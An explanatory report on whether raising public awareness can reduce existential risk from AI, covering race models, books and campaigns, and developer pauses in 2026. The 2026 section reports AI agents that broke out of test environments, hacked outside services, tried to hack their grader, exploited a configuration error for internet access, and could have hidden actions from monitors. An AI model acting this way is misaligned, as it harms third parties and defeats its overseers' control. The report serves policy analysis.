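# Public awareness as a way to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and its limits

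## What the argument for public awareness claims

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody is known to have built it. The developers of today's most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the most likely to do so, and some of the warnings come from inside those companies. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

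Advocates of public awareness take the risk from advanced AI as given and ask who can reduce it, and how. Many people think the danger is imaginary. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to one of the campaigners, treats the takeover scenario as a science-fiction trope and argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity, for instance from pandemics or asteroids, than to destroy it.

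One answer is technical safety work, meaning research and engineering that makes AI systems safer or shows whether they are safe. Much of it concerns alignment, or making a system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A non-technical intervention, such as a law, treaty, boycott or documentary, tries to change what people, companies or governments do rather than how the systems work. Some non-technical work still requires engineering knowledge. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has a team that studies how governments could monitor the chips that developers use to train AI. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said the work was meant to help governments halt the development of superintelligence, so this report counts it as non-technical.

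Raising public awareness is an unusually indirect way to reduce existential risk from AI. A documentary about extinction, for example, can help only if its viewers influence other people.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers, left alone, will not take enough care.
2. People can come to understand the risk and believe in it.
3. Their belief will become a priority that they act on.
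4. That priority will move governments and companies.
5. The resulting limits will bind developers and lower the risk.

Advocates seldom set out every step of the argument, but Wilson comes close in *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum essay. He argues that market incentives and international competition will stop companies from slowing down voluntarily, and that only a mass movement can force governments to step in. He expects the resulting delay to give technical researchers time they would not otherwise have, so he sees outreach as a way to support technical work rather than replace it.

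The premise that developers will not take enough care unprompted is the reason for looking outside the companies. If developers will take enough care, a public campaign could fail completely without making anyone less safe. Otherwise, the other four premises must all hold for the campaign to work as its backers intend.

Wilson relies on history to support the political steps of the argument. He credits the nuclear disarmament movement with helping to produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and climate activists with making the Paris Agreement of 2015 possible. The climate example is weaker than it looks, because two of the movements he names, Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion, began in 2018, three years after the agreement. A list of campaigns that preceded treaties also cannot show how often campaigns fail.

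MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* argues that elected policymakers want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to lay audiences, told Transformer that the task is to "make unsafe AI bad for business".

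Advocates disagree most about the limits they seek. Wilson wants governments to slow development until researchers can show that it is safe. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not address the extinction threat and that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence would. MIRI wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. If they don't, it wants them to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later.

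These differences matter for the last premise because a modest law, though easier to pass than a global halt, would not lower the risk by much if MIRI is right about the danger. MIRI's staff fear this outcome, and they expect the usual bargaining to turn most legislation into an ineffective compromise. Developers would then carry on much as before.

### What an aware and worried voter may still not do

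People who write about public opinion on AI often conflate four things. Awareness is having heard of the risk and understood roughly why some experts believe in it. Concern is believing the risk is real enough to worry about. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things a person votes or acts on. Public pressure is voters, customers, staff, investors or neighbours rewarding or punishing politicians or companies.

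Dana, a hypothetical voter who works as a nurse, has listened to a long interview about superintelligence and could explain why some researchers fear losing control of it. She sincerely tells a pollster that she is worried, but she votes on hospital staffing and rent. She does not know what either candidate thinks about AI, has never written to her representative, and pays every month for a chatbot from one of the companies that worry her. Dana has awareness and concern, but the issue has no salience for her and she puts no pressure on anybody. Her representative would have no reason to notice her, even though a poll would count her as a success for the campaign.

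Salience alone would not be enough either. Suppose Dana came to care about AI more than any other issue, but both candidates held the same position on it, or her district was so safe that her vote could not matter. She would need another way to apply pressure, such as cancelling her subscription along with many others.

Surveys can easily miss these distinctions. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation that tries to reduce extinction risks by informing public debate, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts as aware anyone who writes "AI" or something similar, including "robots". By this measure, awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in August 2026. The open question has the advantage of not suggesting AI to respondents. But someone could write "robots" after seeing a film, without understanding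 the experts' reasons, and someone who does understand them might rank three other dangers higher. The foundation calls the method rough and puts more weight on the trend than on the 34%.

Its director, Otto Barten, has named low awareness as a major reason why bills such as SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, do not become law. He asks why anyone would solve a problem they do not see. That is a fair argument that awareness might be necessary, but it gives no reason to think awareness is sufficient. SB-1047 is also an awkward example, because the state legislature passed it and the governor then vetoed it.

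MIRI is fairly careful not to overstate what its publicity has achieved. In its appeal to donors, it reported that interviews with its leaders had drawn millions of views and that members of Congress had said a book by its staff influenced their thinking. But it also wrote that "the end goal is not media coverage", and that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action.

### Why the weakest step matters most

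A little arithmetic shows what is at stake in keeping the steps apart. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody should read them as estimates. Grant that developers will not take enough care on their own. Then give each of the other four steps a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it holds if the steps before it have held. Say 0.9 that people come to believe in the risk, 0.7 that belief becomes a priority, 0.5 that the priority moves governments and companies, and 0.2 that the resulting limits bind developers and lower the risk. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product:

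0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.063

If a perfect communications campaign made public belief certain, the first number would rise to 1.0, and the probability of the whole chain would rise from 0.063 to 0.07. If belief stayed the same but someone doubled the chance that limits work, from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of the whole chain would double to 0.126.

The same holds for equal gains. Adding 0.1 to a single step has these effects:

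| Step that improves by 0.1 | Invented starting value | Whole chain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People believe in the risk | 0.9 | 0.070 |
| Belief becomes a priority | 0.7 | 0.072 |
| The priority moves governments and companies | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| The limits bind developers and lower the risk | 0.2 | 0.095 |

In general, raising a step from *p* to *p* + *d* multiplies the whole chain by (*p* + *d*)/*p*, so the same increase helps most where *p* is smallest. The chain also can't exceed its weakest step. If the last number stays at 0.2, raising every other step to 1 only brings the chain to 0.2.

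Campaigners should not necessarily put all their money into the weakest step, because it may be weak precisely because it is very hard to improve. Suppose a given budget could raise the probability of belief by 0.1 or the chance of effective limits by only 0.01. The probability of the whole chain would reach 0.070 in the first case and about 0.066 in the second, so the money would do more good spent on belief. Improving one step can also weaken another. A frightening advertisement might convince many people, but only shallowly, and shallow belief is less likely to become a priority.

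The product also leaves out some routes to the same result. An official might read a briefing paper and act on it without voters being involved, and a partial success at some step might still do some good. A low probability would not make the argument wrong, because a 6% chance of averting extinction would be well worth having if the alternatives are worse. MIRI's recent history shows that it defends its own strategy in roughly this way.

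### From private persuasion to public campaigns

For most of its history, concern about AI extinction risk was limited to insiders. MIRI is the clearest example. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent the next two decades on community-building and technical research, and directed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work themselves.

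According to Transformer, the wider field kept quiet partly because its members thought that a few researchers with access to executives and policymakers could achieve more than a public debate, and that publicity might set off the race they feared. They had some grounds for that fear, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on superintelligence helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

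The Existential Risk Observatory broke with this habit early, arguing in the 2021 post that introduced the foundation that communication with a general audience was neglected even by the standards of a neglected field. It expected wider awareness to bring more talent, funding and institutes, a higher priority for the problem, and a more diverse group of people working on it. Most of these benefits concern enlarging the field of experts, and hardly any involve voters forcing governments to act. The emphasis on regulation appears in Barten's later writing.

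The founders also answered the worry that publicity might cause panic, passivity or political polarisation. They had looked at social media responses to earlier newspaper articles and found little of any of these. This offers some reassurance, but responses to a handful of articles are not much evidence of how people would respond to a mass campaign.

Concern about AI risk reached a much larger audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No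 leader of Meta signed. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement should "open up discussion". The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC by email that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The statement committed its signatories to nothing, but it made the fear of extinction much harder to dismiss as a fringe opinion.

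MIRI changed course the same year, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. This was good evidence that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would act. Bourgon himself wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

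Even then, the *Communications Strategy* named policymakers and their staff, not the public, as MIRI's main audience. MIRI judged that addressing them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, since some cannot assess the technical claims and most answer to voters. It therefore set out to reach their advisers and the general public as well. It chose blunt language because its staff thought milder language would not motivate such drastic measures. It also asked people who had long known about the risk but kept silent to start talking about it with their friends and families.

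In a footnote to MIRI's strategy update, one staff member disagreed. They argued that research was MIRI's real advantage, and that influencing decision-makers inside AI companies would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for regulation.

MIRI left protests and grass-roots organising to others, and new groups took them up. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in developing the most capable systems. ControlAI lobbies legislators to ban superintelligence and asks website visitors to take action. The protest movement is still small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office.

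Money is less of a constraint than it was. MIRI has received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). By November 2026 MIRI had launched *Do not accept*, a film and website that present the risks of AI as terms and conditions the public never agreed to. An early critic, rcc, liked the idea of an emotional appeal but complained in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would lead to extinction. By this account, viewers who did not already know the argument would be persuaded only that human extinction is bad.

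## Why developers may not slow down by themselves

The first premise of the argument is that developers will not take enough care if left alone. This can be true even if none of them has bad intentions, because of an externality, which is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A developer that moves fast keeps most of the gain in revenue, investment and staff, but if its haste leads to a catastrophe, it bears only a small share of the harm.

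A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose skipping three months of safety tests is worth 20 units, 15 to the developer and 5 to its customers. Suppose it also adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm to the world, including 100 to the developer. The expected harm is 100 units for the world but only 1 for the developer. Skipping the tests therefore leaves the developer 14 units better off and the world as a whole 80 units worse off.

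Extinction is an unusual externality because it would also kill the developer's own staff, so even a selfish executive has some reason to be careful. But almost all the harm would fall on the other eight billion people, and the executive might accept a risk that they would refuse, for the chance of a fortune and a place in history. The company's finances give little extra reason for care. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that bankrupts it costs its shareholders as much as one a thousand times worse.

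Some developers acknowledge the problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks from AI more acute.

### Two games that need different remedies

An externality can arise with only one company. Rivals make the problem worse, because what a developer gains from being careful then depends on what the others do. Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables like the ones below, in which two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's, and the numbers are again invented.

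In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each go fast or be careful. If B is careful, A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

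Promises do not help, because once A trusts B to be careful, A gains 2 by breaking its own promise. Inspection alone does not help either, because A would still do better by going fast even if it could watch everything B did. Enforcement works, because a penalty of more than 2 for going fast would make care the better choice whatever the other developer did. Developers who play the game many times might also keep each other careful by threatening to retaliate in later rounds, but that threat is weak if the first breach wins the race or ends the world.

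An assurance game looks similar but behaves differently:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B goes fast, A does better by going fast, getting 2 instead of 0. It is therefore stable for both to be careful or for both to go fast, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's average payoff is 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from going fast, so A does better on average by being careful only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two developers who would both much prefer that everyone be careful could still race if each thought the other was only 60% likely to be careful.

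This second game requires no penalties, because an inspector whom both sides trusted could raise *p* above two-thirds, and each developer would then be careful out of self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, campaigners need a government willing to impose penalties, whereas in an assurance game developers could in principle arrange credible inspections among themselves, which would make the first premise much weaker.

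OpenAI's description of its own position sounds like the assurance game. In an essay of 30 November 2026, the company's leaders wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They want shared standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. That may well be sincere, but such statements can't show which game the developers are in, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and would have good reason to write the same thing.

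### How a race erodes safety

In both tables, developers take either full care or none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which each team instead chooses how much safety to give up.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

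A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* sets how much a team can gain by taking fewer precautions. When *μ* is small, the teams are close in ability, so a little recklessness can decide the race.

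The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have settled on the same *s*, and one considers cutting it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own working AI to a rival's by *e*. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

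*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If that formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* to 1 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
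|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, at *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

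Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But more information does not always increase risk. When enmity is 0.5, the table shows less risk if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

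The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that there is a single winner, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, which real developers don't. But teams in the model cut safety even though a disaster is the worst possible outcome for all of them. So convincing executives that they would die along with everyone else would not be enough to stop a race.

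OpenAI says it will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. Publishing this would reveal OpenAI's capability to rivals, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of information can make teams less careful. Players of an assurance game instead need information about their rivals' precautions, such as an inspector's report. Openness about capability might still be worth the risk if it helped developers reach an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

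### Grace's doubt that there is a race at all

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people have been too quick to assume that developers are stuck in an arms race. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compared three games. In her arms race, building costs 1 unit and whoever builds alone takes 10 from the other player, so building always pays. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody who understands the game wants to build. Her third game lies in between. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10. If they survive, a lone builder still takes 10 from the other. The average payoffs are:

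| | The other does not build | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best to copy the other, which makes this an assurance game. With Grace's other numbers held fixed, if the chance of doom is below 45%, building is best whatever the other player does. Between 45% and 90%, copying the other player is best, and above 90%, not building is best whatever the other player does. Grace stresses that she made up all the parameters, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

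She also built a spreadsheet model in which restraint can be the better choice even against a rival that puts all its effort into speed. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a player that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. Focusing on safety is still the player's better choice, because half of its safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The result depends on the inputs, and she claims only that it is far from obvious that racing is wise.

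Developers are plainly racing, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that their behaviour does not reveal their incentives. Several cities might rush to haul large wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, but their haste would not show that any of them was wise to want a horse.

This is a good objection to the claim that developers have no choice, but it weakens the first premise much less, because a developer that races by mistake is still racing. A developer also acts on the danger it believes in, even if that belief is wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Someone who holds both views is near the arms-race end of Grace's scale and, in the other model,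 has high enmity towards at least some rivals. If Grace is right, the remedy may be to change what developers believe, which would make them an important audience for outreach in their own right.

Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, nuclear energy and some medical research. These examples show that restraint is possible, but many of them depended on regulators, laws or stigma, as advocates of public pressure would expect. Her best example of self-restraint is the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised among themselves.

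### What developers did in 2026

Theory does not settle whether developers will restrain themselves, so their behaviour matters. Early 2026 brought evidence that they may not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as the company's models become more dangerous. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready, but a rewrite that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The first premise predicts this, since the company had made its caution depend on its position in the race.

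Then in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a controlled test environment. They hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Amodei emphasised that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they had also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

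Immediately after the incident, OpenAI halted some work in its research clusters that involved frontier models able to run code. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI says its tighter security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

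Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the August pause to the break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI insisted that it was raising its standards as models became more capable, not simply reacting to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

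OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

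OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

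In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

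Three months later, Anthropic announced a longer delay, putting off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the company's alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving later models.

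These pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of the first premise. A developer in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not stop at all, and OpenAI says its September pause set it back against competitors. But the pauses were short. Apart from the shelved release, the longest with a stated length was six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Campaigners who want governments to hold back superintelligence until someone can show it is safe are seeking much longer delays.

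Most of the stoppages followed accidents or worrying test results that threatened the developer itself, since a company whose agents hack other businesses can expect lawsuits and lost customers. These stoppages are good evidence that developers respond to harms they would have to pay for, but the externality argument is about harms that fall on others. Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample because no accident prompted it, though even that delay partly protected the company's most valuable property.

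### The call to "pace the frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down, which he had not previously favoured. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He came to support slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

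Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

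Other chief executives quickly agreed, at least in general terms. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting. He now said that OpenAI, too, would let in outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

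Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July break-in, which came out of a test rather than a public product.

Embedded evaluators are the sort of remedy that suits an assurance game, so their progress is a fair test of whether developers can solve the problem without outside force. The early signs are mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but believes that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

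By November, Amodei was asking for legislation on testing, auditing and the speed of AI self-improvement. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would favour it over competitors, so his position may be partly self-interested. Even so, the view that developers will take enough care unprompted is hard to defend when the head of one of the most safety-minded developers rejects it.

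### Whether the public had anything to do with it

Amodei's main argument for optimism is that developers can also compete to be safe, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but if he is right, developers respond to people outside their management. Staff, customers and reporters can press developers only about risks they have heard of.

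There is much less evidence that public opinion led to the pauses themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic cited accidents, test results, security and alignment as their reasons. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, but he presents public deliberation as a good use of the time that pacing would provide, not as his reason for proposing it.

The closest thing to evidence that outside pressure made developers more cautious is timing. Siddiqui wrote that OpenAI's more cautious attitude followed resignations, viral warnings from former researchers, and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments, amid growing unease inside the company and among the public. Alberto thought that safety worries had gone mainstream after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and that this had made people more receptive to Amodei's essay. Either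 account may be correct, and companies have reasons not to admit that outsiders pushed them. But OpenAI's August pause came before Coxon's resignation, and the break-in, the warnings and the public alarm all came within about two months, so their effects are very hard to separate.

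## How popular books are meant to raise awareness

It takes a long time to explain to staff, customers and voters why AI might cause extinction. Most people's first thought is that humans could switch a dangerous machine off. The usual answer is that a capable enough system would anticipate this and prevent it. That raises the question of why a machine would resist being switched off, and the answer raises another question. A book has room for dozens of these exchanges, compared with one or two in a newspaper article.

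Darren McKee wrote *Uncontrollable* (2023) to introduce AI risk to readers with no technical background. In forum comments from the time, he complained that the arguments for worrying about AI were scattered across forums, blog posts and podcasts. He wanted one accessible source that people could discuss, hand out and draw on for other materials. He thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years earlier, on five to ten such books about AI, biological threats and similar risks. He also admitted that his own book might help but not be enough.

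Critics also find it useful to have the argument in one place. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, complained in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer. They settled on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as the closest thing to one.

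A new book also gives journalists a reason to cover an old argument. Yudkowsky had been making roughly the same argument for two decades when Semafor interviewed him and Soares four days before their book came out, for Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). A translation can prompt coverage again. A year later, Linß's *Maschine gegen Mensch* (2026), a German news agency's review, covered the book as a new title from a Munich publisher. Being a bestselling co-author is also a lasting credential. In September 2026, the news site Zeteo ran a pair of essays for and against the extinction warnings. The first was *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* by Soares (2026), whom the site introduced by his book.

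Articles can also do some of this, sometimes faster. John Sherman, the campaigner who wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, knew nothing about AI until he stumbled across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, according to Transformer. That article needed no launch campaign. Reach is therefore probably not a book's main advantage, and the sales figures below also suggest this.

### Two ways a book could work

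A popular book is meant to work directly by convincing its readers of the risk, so that they join the worried public that the rest of the argument depends on. It can also work indirectly if it changes what a few influential people do, even though most of the public never reads it.

A book can become a bestseller while reaching few people directly. The political writer Richard Hanania, promoting his own book in *Preorder Kakistocracy, Get One-Year Paid Subscription*, reports that most sources put the threshold for the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction bestseller list at 5,000 to 10,000 sales in a week, though the newspaper keeps its formula secret. Ten thousand buyers would be roughly one in 27,000 American adults. By comparison, *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary on AI risk, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), and its trailer had drawn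 5.8 million YouTube views by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

McKee did not expect most people to read his book either, noting that most people read few books and even fewer non-fiction books other than memoirs. He hoped that some readers would care once they knew more, that their concern would interest people with more power, and that those people would fund safety research and governance. A book also reaches a much larger group indirectly, including Dana, the worried nurse in the earlier example, who heard an interview.

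The indirect route works through influential people, who may change their minds after reading the book, or may already agree with it and now feel able to say so. The second effect can greatly change what people say in public without persuading anybody. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this can happen in 1978, using a model of crowds in which each person acts once enough others have.

Suppose six officials privately fear superintelligence, but each will speak publicly only after a certain number of other people have: 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Nobody speaks, because nobody will go first. Then a retired general praises a book about extinction, which is enough for the first two officials to speak. There are now three speakers, so the officials who needed 2 and 3 join them, and those five speakers bring in the last two. But if the two boldest officials had each needed two speakers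 instead of one, the general would have remained alone. The same endorsement can therefore lead all six officials to speak or none of them, depending on how many speakers the boldest ones need, and an author can't find that out beforehand.

### What six books ask of their readers

Six books have played a large part in bringing the argument to non-specialists. They are McKee's book, the 2025 book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

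| Book | Central argument | Likely reader | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | A machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and most goals would give it reason to seek power | Academics and technically minded readers | Research on controlling such machines, and cooperation between the projects building them |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | AI could lead to anything from paradise to extinction, and people should decide which future they want | General readers who like popular science | A wide public conversation, and safety research |
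| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Machines with fixed objectives are dangerous, so they should be unsure what people want and learn it from behaviour | General readers and AI researchers | A new foundation for AI research |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | Humanity faces several existential risks, and unaligned AI is the largest | General readers interested in ethics | Careers, donations and institutions devoted to these risks |
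| *Uncontrollable* (2023) | Superintelligence may come soon, and nobody knows how to control it | Readers with no technical background | Public discussion, regulation and safety work |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | The general public and officials | An international halt, and political action to get it |

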